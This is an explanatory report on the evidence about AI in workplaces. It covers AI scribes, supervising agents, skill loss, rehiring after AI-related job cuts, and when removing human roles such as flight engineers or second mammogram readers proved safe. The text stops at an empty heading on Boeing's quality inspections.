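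Two randomized trials measured after-hours work. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians in Wisconsin started using an AI scribe in three waves, in random order. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two products in turn, and there was no group without a scribe. Two larger, nonrandomized comparisons also used the software's logs. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports on one that followed more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five American institutions. The other is *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*.

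| Study | Time spent on notes | After-hours work |
|---|---|---|
| Afshar and Baumann | 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 11 minutes less, not statistically significant |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 3 minutes a day less with one product than the other | Largely unaffected |
| Mass General Brigham | 16 minutes less per day | No significant difference |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | 1.8 minutes less per appointment | No difference |

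The Wisconsin figures exclude extreme values that arose when the researchers adjusted the logs to an eight-hour day. The reduction in after-hours work was significant when those values were included.

So the trials don't show that AI scribes generally increase evening work, or that they greatly reduce it. A third randomized trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), was designed to measure note time and burnout rather than evening work. It tested two products among 238 physicians. One cut note time by 9.5 percent and the other made no significant difference, although doctors used them in only about a third of visits.

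Some studies have found that clinicians do less after-hours documentation when they use AI scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites an evaluation by the Permanente Medical Group that found significantly less after-hours documentation, and a primary care study in which after-hours time in the records system fell by 30 percent. Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians* describes a larger drop of 41 percent in a program where AI generated the text and a remote human scribe entered the final note for the clinician to review. The 181 clinicians had volunteered, and nobody has yet compared the program with AI alone, but they may have worked less after hours because the scribes cleaned up the AI's text for them.

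Doctors often estimate that AI scribes save them much more time than the logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians in the survey reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. Scribes may still make the day easier, even if they don't shorten it much. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. That study had no control group, and *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of such research, rated its risk of bias as serious. But the Wisconsin trial and the trial of 238 physicians also found signs of less burnout.

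For most of these doctors, AI replaced their own typing. In Wisconsin, only 12 of the 66 participants had used a human scribe before, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up their scribe. Yet the health system has since cut the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35, reducing its costs by $4.4 million. We can't tell from the trial how this change affected those 215 clinicians' work in the evenings. Clinicians who used to receive notes that a person had already edited might now spend longer checking their notes.

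### One person's account of making a chatbot work

*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-hand account of the work of instructing an AI system. Shang Chieh Lee, the first author, was trying to let non-technical university staff ask Microsoft's Copilot questions about a staff development fund. The fund's log would grow to more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too many for Copilot to read at once.

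Lee wrote a program that joined the raw data and summarized it in small reports, and gave those to Copilot instead. To the staff, it would look as if the chatbot had read the log. Lee recognized this as articulation work, the coordinating and repairing that Strauss had described. Most of it was invisible to the rest of the university.

The technical work was easier than dealing with colleagues and managers. Colleagues worried about losing their jobs, so Lee kept the project focused on helping them with their work. A manager reputed to know about computers publicly questioned Lee's job title. A senior leader insisted that the project must cost nothing and go through central approval, and progress once stopped for months until a senior academic intervened. Lee eventually pursued the project with academics in other faculties.

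This is one side of a dispute, told by a participant who kept notes. The manager may have had good reasons to want the project in a centrally managed system. Lee's program had become what IT departments call a shadow system, software that people rely on but nobody officially maintains, so it might break if Lee left. A current AI model could probably write the program in a few minutes, but it couldn't have got the senior academic to step in.

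### Supervising an agent that works for hours

A chatbot's user usually sees each answer as it arrives, while an agent may work alone for hours and return with a finished job. Whether this saves time depends on how long a person would have taken, and how much human work remains. Let *I* be the hours spent instructing the agent, *C* the hours spent checking its work, *p* its chance of success and *R* the hours needed to repair a failure. On average the person spends:

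human time = *I* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*

Suppose a job takes a person four hours. Instructing the agent takes half an hour, checking its work takes an hour, and if the agent fails, the person has to do the whole job themselves.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Compared with doing it yourself |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 hours | 0.5 hours lost |
| 50% | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours saved |
| 75% | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours saved |
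| 95% | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours saved |

The agent breaks even at a success rate of 37.5 percent, so it can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. At high success rates, people spend most of the remaining time instructing the agent and checking its work, so a better agent helps only if it needs less of both.

The formula assumes that the checker spots every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the average time at a 75 percent success rate falls from 2.5 hours to 2, because no one repairs the missed failures. Careless checking therefore appears to save more time, even though one job in eight goes out wrong.

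Some of the best measurements come from studies of programmers. In a randomized trial by the research group METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the data were consistent with anything from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR suspected that the true saving was larger, because developers were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

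Agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure is a good guide to their speed today. METR also had trouble measuring how much of a person's time each task took, because some developers ran several agents at once. Long-running agents make this problem worse.

Reorganizing a workplace to suit AI agents is also work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles around the AI. A company that timed individual tasks would count the benefit of this reorganization but not the hours spent on it.

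### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples such as industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people to do the tasks they can't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

The person then gets the hardest cases with the least preparation. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand get worse at it, so a former expert may be out of practice when an emergency arrives. They also need to know what the plant has been doing to decide what to do next, which is hard if they have only been glancing at a screen. Few people can watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the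 operator may have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

The problem was easy to miss in early automated plants because their supervisors had once run them by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the systems were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would not have. She also found it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

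When software handles 95 of every 100 invoices in an accounts office, a clerk gets the five strangest. That can be a better job. At Cabot Bank, clerks who dealt only with exceptions earned more after the bank trained them for broader jobs. But a new clerk who has never processed an ordinary invoice may not see what is strange about those five.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator. An employer could similarly have clerks process a few invoices without AI every week, though this would take up some of the time that the AI saved. This is worthwhile only for skills that people still need, unlike reading shorthand, which few managers need now.

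### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested for skill loss at four Polish colonoscopy centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days and not on others.

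The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of six percentage points would mean that doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

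The drop may have other causes. The doctors examined different patients before and after, and nobody randomized when the centers adopted AI. The centers also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 before, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed, although doctors looking less carefully could also explain it.

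Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, a habit that a reminder might correct. The study is a good reason to monitor detection rates when doctors work without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI made anyone less skilled.

There is better evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent and the other group scored 67 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code, so how people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. The experiment covered only one short session,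 so it can't show whether the gap would last.

### Who trains the next checkers?

Routine intermediary jobs also taught people to recognize mistakes. Beech's receptionists learned from every question they took to a doctor, and Canada's pay advisers needed several years to master the job. If AI does the routine work, employers may stop hiring the beginners who would later have checked it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen sharply in the United States since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same pattern in Denmark and could also see which employers had adopted chatbots. Early-career employment had done no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which suggests that something else caused the decline, at least until the end of 2024.

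Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found, by contrast, that junior employment fell at American companies that adopted generative AI, compared with those that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. They identified adopters from job advertisements that mentioned generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this measures chatbot use well, since an employer can give everyone a chatbot without advertising for a specialist. The advertisements may instead identify companies building AI into their operations, which could plausibly affect junior jobs more.

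The companies that Anthropic interviewed in 2026 described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They had all chosen to use Claude, and the interviews don't measure how much of the reduction AI caused. But the companies used more capable systems than Danish workers had in 2024.

The damage from a hiring freeze would take years to appear. Suppose a company needs one new senior reviewer each year and training takes five years. If half of the trainees leave before finishing, it has to hire two beginners a year. If it stops hiring after 2026, its last trainees will qualify in 2031, and the first shortage will come in 2032. Until then, the company saves the salaries of up to ten trainees without running short of reviewers.

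An employer could hire trained people from other companies, but only if those companies have kept training them. AI might also be good enough by 2032 to need fewer reviewers, or might help beginners learn faster than they do now. An employer counting on either development could keep a few trainees in case it doesn't happen. The trainees would need to try each case before seeing the AI's answer, so they would be slower than the AI on every practice case.

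## How often do employers rehire for roles they cut for AI, and why?

An employer that cuts a role too early can try to fill it again, as Canada did when it hired pay advisers after Phoenix failed. By late 2026, enough companies had reportedly rehired after replacing people with AI that the pattern had a nickname, the "AI boomerang". Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that it is hard to know how common these reversals are, and that companies don't always announce them. The best-known cases involve fewer returning workers than the headlines suggest.

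### Four famous cases

In February 2024 the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna said that AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service employees and satisfying customers just as well, according to heise's *After AI offensive*. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far. Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reports that he wanted customers to always be able to speak to a person.

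The 700 figure measured workload, not layoffs, and Klarna did not rehire 700 people. It started with two freelance agents, who could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden for pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41, presumably per hour) (Fortune, 2025). Klarna hoped that such agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it was outsourcing, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Most of the new jobs would therefore have replaced outsourced human jobs rather than work done by the AI. Klarna has since directly hired what it calls a "small number" of skilled people and says it needs human agents for complex and sensitive cases (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*), while the AI still handles the easy ones.

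The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025, saying an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. At the same time, it was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026). The bank reversed the cuts and called them an "error" (Information Age, *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI*, 2026).

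Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls per person, so in a 38-hour week each call would have to take more than 50 minutes of staff time. The bank may have expected other savings too, but a manager could have done this calculation before the bank announced the cuts.

Ford's case is often exaggerated. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after automated quality systems fell short. It added them over three years, and only some were former employees, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Others were new recruits or existing employees who were promoted, so the figure doesn't show how many engineers Ford had replaced with AI, if any. Illingworth exaggerates the case by saying that Ford let its veterans go and then put 350 of them back.

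Before a design reaches the factory, the engineers look for parts that are likely to fail. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. That June, Ford came first among mainstream brands in an industry survey of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. Its chief executive said that lower warranty and recall costs were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Ford credits both the engineers and the AI, and because it was changing both, outsiders can't separate their effects.

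Accounts of IBM conflict. Information Age says the company cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to automate their work, then rehired some because its bots couldn't do tasks that needed empathy or subjective judgment. Illingworth describes something closer to a success, with IBM's human resources agent, AskHR, answering 94 percent of employees' questions without passing them to a person. In February 2026 the company said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for what its head of human resources called "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do".

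Hiring more beginners isn't the same as rehiring the human resources staff whose work AskHR took over, and neither account includes how many returned. Of the four companies, only the Commonwealth Bank clearly restored the jobs it had cut for AI.

### Two surveys that count different things

Two surveys from 2026 supply most of the numbers in news reports. Robert Half, a staffing company, asked hiring managers about their organizations. SHL, which sells tests for job applicants and employees, had a research firm ask workers about themselves. Both companies benefit if employers decide they need to hire people or choose them more carefully. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) details SHL's method.

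| | Robert Half | SHL |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Hiring managers | 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers |
| The percentage is a share of | Managers whose organizations had cut roles because of AI | All the workers in the survey |
| What counts | The organization later restored the same role or a similar one | The worker said that AI had replaced them and the same employer had asked them back |
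| Result | 32% in the United States | 19.1% in the United States, 13% in Britain, 16% overall |

The denominators in rehiring figures are easy to mix up. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers, reports that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back. More detailed reports give the figure as a share of employers that had cut roles, not of all employers as that wording suggests. Hong's headline on SHL's survey makes the opposite mistake. It gives nearly 20 percent as the share of American workers replaced by AI who are being asked back, when the figure is a share of all the American workers SHL surveyed.

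Robert Half's figure would be much lower as a share of all employers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that only 20 percent of 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced staff while adopting AI. Orgvue, a software company, found in 2025 that 39 percent of more than 1,000 business leaders had made cuts because of AI. If 32 percent of the employers that made cuts later reversed one, that would be about 6 percent of all employers using Gartner's figure and 12 percent using Orgvue's. These estimates are rough because they combine surveys of different people.

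Robert Half's percentage also doesn't measure how many jobs came back. An organization that cut fifty roles and restored one counts the same as an organization that restored all fifty. And the person hired for a "similar" role may never have worked there before.

SHL's respondents reported being asked to return, and some may have declined. Only 8 percent of those asked back said they would refuse whatever the terms. About half wanted a substantial raise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40 percent wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their role.

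### Could one in five American workers have been asked back?

About 163 million Americans have jobs. If 19.1 percent of them had lost a job to AI and then been invited back, that would be 31 million people. Even at the bottom of the survey's margin of error, which CNBC gave as five percentage points, it would be 23 million.

Announced job cuts are far below this. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 112,713 from January to July 2026, when SHL finished its survey, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The total is about 168,000.

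Challenger's count misses unannounced layoffs, and some employers may not mention AI when it was the reason. But the true number would have to be more than 180 times higher to match SHL's, even if every one of those workers were invited to return. Cuts for all reasons are also far too few. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 1,170,821 for the first eleven months of 2025 and 692,510 for the same months of 2026, which together are about 6 percent of 31 million.

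The results of a Gallup survey in early 2026 are consistent with this. Gallup asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words, and 1 percent named AI or automation. The question would miss people who had already gone back to work, whereas SHL surveyed only people with jobs. Still, if AI had replaced tens of millions of workers, far more than 1 percent of those still unemployed should have mentioned it.

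SHL's figure is therefore almost certainly much too high as an estimate of how many people lost a job to AI and were invited back. Some respondents may have been thinking of a lost task or shift, and some may have clicked "yes" without reading carefully. Twenty-four percent of workers aged 18 to 24 said they had been cut and invited back, although many of them can't have been working for long.

### What personnel records and job advertisements show

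Personnel records are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* analyzed records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organizations and found that 5.3 percent of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. On average they came back in just under six months. They got a 5 percent raise, compared with 2 percent for colleagues who had stayed.

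Most of this rehiring had nothing to do with current AI. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* says the records run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rate was fairly stable over that time, with a recent rise that Visier could not explain. The 5.3 percent is most useful as a baseline for how often employers rehire people regardless of AI.

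That baseline makes Robert Half's figure look less remarkable. If each person who loses a job has a 5.3 percent chance of returning, independently of the others, a company that cuts seven people has a 32 percent chance of rehiring at least one (1 − 0.947⁷). That matches the share of American managers who reported restoring a role.

The comparison is rough. Robert Half also counts new people hired for similar roles, so the ordinary rate by its definition is probably higher than Visier's. But if some companies rehire many people and others none, fewer companies will rehire at least one person than if rehires were spread evenly. Even so, it could be quite normal for a third of organizations to reverse at least one cut.

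Job advertisements could show whether companies are trying to refill the roles they cut. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, compared advertisements with data on AI adoption and found no reduction in total postings at firms or in industries that used more AI. They did not break the postings down by occupation, so a company could have stopped advertising for clerks and started advertising for engineers without changing their result.

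LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports that overall job postings have been steady since 2022, but customer service postings are down 30 percent. If most companies that replaced customer service staff were now trying to rehire, we might expect those postings to have recovered. The decline doesn't prove that AI works well in customer service, because employers also advertise less when fewer people quit.

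None of these studies tracked a role from an AI-related cut to a new advertisement and hire. The job-advertisement databases record the employer, occupation and date, so a researcher could match them with companies' announcements to see how often companies readvertise jobs they said AI would do.

### Why employers bring roles back

A restored role is easy to read as proof that a person had been doing hidden work, but there are at least four other explanations. They predict different patterns:

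| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The employer discovered hidden work too late | It wants the same people back, or others who know the organization, for duties missing from the old job description |
| The AI performed worse than expected | Reversals follow errors in the tasks the AI was given, and become rarer as models improve |
| Customers wanted to deal with people | Reversals are concentrated in jobs with customer contact, even where the AI gives correct answers |
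| AI was an excuse for the layoffs | Employers rehire when sales or budgets recover, often in roles where they had barely used AI |
| Ordinary turnover | Employers rehire just as often after layoffs that have nothing to do with AI |

Managers' reasons for rehiring give some support to the hidden-work explanation. In Robert Half's American survey, 40 percent of managers who had restored roles said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers often miss work beyond the formal job description, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, added that companies don't always document their data processing and bookkeeping procedures well. The accounting office that Suchman studied had documented its procedure, but the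 procedure had no step for a missing page.

But managers chose almost every reason about equally often. HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives the results of Robert Half's survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, where 34 percent of those who had cut roles restored them. They gave these reasons:

| Reason for restoring the role | Share of managers |
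|---|---|
| AI needed more human oversight than expected | 38% |
| Business demand increased | 38% |
| The role involved relationships that AI couldn't manage | 37% |
| Teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools | 37% |
| The role needed institutional knowledge or context | 36% |
| Productivity gains fell short | 35% |
| Risk or compliance problems emerged | 35% |
| Remaining staff were burned out or overworked | 33% |

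The percentages add up to 289, so the average manager picked about three reasons. Eight answers fall within five points of each other, so the survey gives little evidence of which mattered most. Managers may have ticked whatever sounded plausible. The list also mixes failures of AI with other reasons. A company that restores a role because business has grown may have been right to cut it, and a team that never used the new tools hasn't tested whether those tools could do the job.

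Of the four companies, the Commonwealth Bank is the clearest case of AI falling short of expectations, since its bot was supposed to reduce calls but they kept coming. Ford's quality systems also fell short, though Poon's explanation suggests a link with hidden work. Ford gave the AI its written design requirements, but veteran engineers presumably knew of ways parts could fail that nobody had written down.

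Klarna fits the customer-demand explanation best. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested its chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents exactly, didn't make things up, and quickly passed the conversation to a person. Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, stressed in an interview that customers should know there would always be a human if they wanted one.

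Customer demand is a weaker explanation for reversals in general. If it were the main cause, customer support should have one of the highest rehiring rates. In the Robert Half results that TechSpot reports, finance had the highest rate at 44 percent, followed by human resources at 35 percent and technology at 32 percent, with customer support slightly lower. But finance and human resources staff also deal with people, including colleagues, who may prefer a human.

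Some layoffs blamed on AI probably had other causes. Challenger takes employers' reasons at face value, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about weak sales. Julie Averill, a former executive at the clothing company Lululemon, calls it "AI washing" when a company attributes job cuts to efficiency gains that don't exist yet (Fortune, 2026). A Resume.org survey suggests that six in ten companies have used AI as a scapegoat for layoffs, according to the business association NJBIA. Block's layoffs raised the same doubts. When a company rehires after layoffs it wrongly blamed on AI, it hasn't learned whether AI could do the work, because AI was never doing it.

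The evidence so far doesn't rule out ordinary turnover as the explanation for rehiring. Visier also found that managers returned at a rate 68 percent higher than other employees, and people with 10 to 15 years at the company returned at a rate 42 percent higher than everyone else. Employers were already rehiring these people before AI could have replaced them. Companies may have underestimated the hidden work that middle managers and experienced staff do, but these people might also be easier to rehire because executives know them and how to reach them.

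The best test would compare rehiring after AI-related layoffs with rehiring after other layoffs at similar companies in the same months. If, for example, 15 percent of people returned after the AI-related layoffs and 5 percent after the others, turnover couldn't explain the difference. Researchers would then need to know which tasks the returning people did to tell whether companies rehired them because their jobs included hidden work or because the AI performed poorly.

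### What rehiring cannot show

Many employers that cut a role for AI never restore it, and some of them probably lost nothing. Careerminds, an outplacement firm, surveyed human resources leaders about replacing roles with automation, and 21.4 percent said AI had fully replaced those roles without operational problems. Another 66.1 percent said it had successfully replaced some roles but not all, and 12.3 percent said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. All 600 respondents had made layoffs in the previous year, according to Innovative Human Capital. Their answers may be too favorable, because people tend to defend their own decisions.

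If these answers are about right, far more employers have had trouble than have rehired. About 78 percent of Careerminds' respondents reported at least some roles that AI had not successfully replaced or problems that outweighed the benefits, while about a third of Robert Half's respondents restored a role. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many employers had problems but did not restore the roles. They may have passed the leftover work to colleagues or to cheaper workers abroad, or accepted slower service. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that most companies would move the work abroad when they reversed AI layoffs.

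Other employers may not have noticed a loss. A bank whose phone queues grow will find out within days because it can count the calls, but a payroll office that loses the clerk who questioned odd timesheets may overpay people for years without anyone connecting the errors to the clerk's absence. Employers are therefore most likely to rehire where the damage is easiest to see. Losses from removing informal checks are the hardest to see, so rehiring rates could understate them.

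An employer that rehires for a role it cut may still have saved money. Visier estimates that rehiring cost the American finance industry an extra $19 million in 2024, assuming about 6,000 people with an average salary of $100,000 and a pay premium of 3 percent, or $3,000 each. An employer that goes six months without paying a $100,000 salary saves $50,000. Severance, recruitment and mistakes made in the meantime could easily use that up, and the rehiring figures don't include them. Orgvue data cited by Axios put the full cost of layoffs at $1.27 for every dollar saved.

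Forecasts can't fill these gaps. Gartner expects that employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the people they lay off because of AI by 2029, but that depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Models have improved a lot since Klarna made its claim in early 2024, and an employer that failed with a chatbot then might succeed now. Better models should reduce the number of reversals caused by wrong answers and poor conversation, but they will help less when employers misjudge the job itself. Even a perfect voice bot that saved the Commonwealth Bank 2,000 calls a week would probably not have done the work of 45 people.

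## When has removing a human role been safe, and how can an organization tell in advance?

Airlines removed the third person from the cockpit, and a Swedish breast screening program stopped having two radiologists read most scans. Researchers found no loss of safety in either case. Boeing eliminated thousands of quality inspections at its aircraft factories and later had to restore some of them. The three cases suggest how an organization can find out what a role does before removing it.

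### From three people in the cockpit to two

Many early jet airliners carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who ran systems such as fuel and electrical power from a side-facing panel. By 1980, smaller jets like the DC-9 had flown with two pilots for about 15 years, and manufacturers were designing larger jets for two pilots as well. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) examined what the third crew member contributed.

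| What the third crew member did | Replacement, in use or proposed in 1981 |
|---|---|
| Ran and monitored the aircraft's systems | Automatic systems with backups, and controls that both pilots could reach |
| Watched for other aircraft | The two pilots and air traffic control, with electronic collision warnings to follow |
| Noticed the pilots' mistakes | Each pilot checking the other |
| Dealt with messages and problems in the cabin | Better-trained cabin crew, and limits on nonessential conversation |
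| Helped if a pilot collapsed | A rule that one pilot takes over if the other twice fails to respond properly |

The union based its case mostly on the informal checks, and it had some evidence. In voluntary reports of near collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time to react, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. Two-person crews also seemed to report more departures from their assigned altitude. But in a study of landing accidents, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of 12 approaches. That study probably understates the value of warnings, because it excludes approaches where a warning prevented an accident.

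The accident records gave a better comparison. These are the rates for scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Three-person crews had a lower accident rate than two-person crews per flight hour but a higher one per departure, because they flew longer flights. Departures are the fairer basis for comparison, since most accidents happen near airports. The large gap in total accidents came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had nothing to do with crew size. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two groups' safety records were statistically indistinguishable.

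The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been from about half to 1.4 times the three-person rate, so the record ruled out a large increase in risk but not a modest one.

Besides accident records, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had since 1965 used a written list of what a crew must do, including navigating and avoiding collisions. To certify the DC-9-80, the newest model, its manufacturer and the FAA flew it on typical airline routes while simulating equipment failures and a pilot's collapse, and making late changes to the approach. ALPA correctly complained that the workload analysis counted physical tasks and ignored mental effort. McLucas and colleagues replied that there was no accepted way to measure mental effort, and recommended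 that manufacturers use simulators more.

The same aircraft had also flown with both crew sizes. United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, while most other American airlines used two.

The union eventually changed its mind, and ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven safe. Airline flying has become much safer since 1981, but collision warnings, engines and training have also improved, so the later record can't isolate the effect of crew size. It does show that airlines could become very safe without flight engineers.

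### Why one pilot is different

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whether such flights would meet its requirement to be at least as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

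The study concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports its finding that today's cockpit technology can't adequately make up for the loss of cross-checking, or for a lone pilot who becomes ill, tired or drowsy. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, welcomed the conclusion and doubts that anyone could ever reduce these risks enough. Pilots have jobs to protect, as the flight engineers' supporters did, but the evidence went against those supporters in 1981, while this study supports keeping two pilots for now.

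The finding means that people who want to remove the second pilot have to show that it is safe, not that flying with one pilot has proved dangerous. After airlines removed the flight engineer, two pilots could still check each other, and either could land the aircraft alone. When one pilot is flying and the other is asleep, nobody else can notice if the first falls asleep too, so a machine would have to notice and wake the other in time.

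### Replacing most second readings of mammograms

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

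The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. A person still examined every scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
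| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 scans, and a 44 percent reduction leaves 112, so about 12 scans in every 100 still had a second reader.

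An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are an unusually good measure of the effect of removing a check, because a missed cancer that keeps growing will often bring the patient to a doctor, whereas most offices learn about an error only if somebody looks for it.

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI-supported method would count as safe only if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the method narrowly passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference this small could be chance.

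Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The European panel thinks most of the extra detections were useful because the cancers were typically small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial also found fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), but it did not measure whether fewer women died.

The trial also does not show that AI can do a radiologist's job alone. The researchers removed most second readings and gave the remaining radiologists a new tool at the same time, so the tool may have offset harm from dropping the readings. When other researchers ran the same version of the AI on past Norwegian scans, it gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found. Only one radiologist would have had a chance to catch the other 12.9 percent.

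### Boeing's quality inspections

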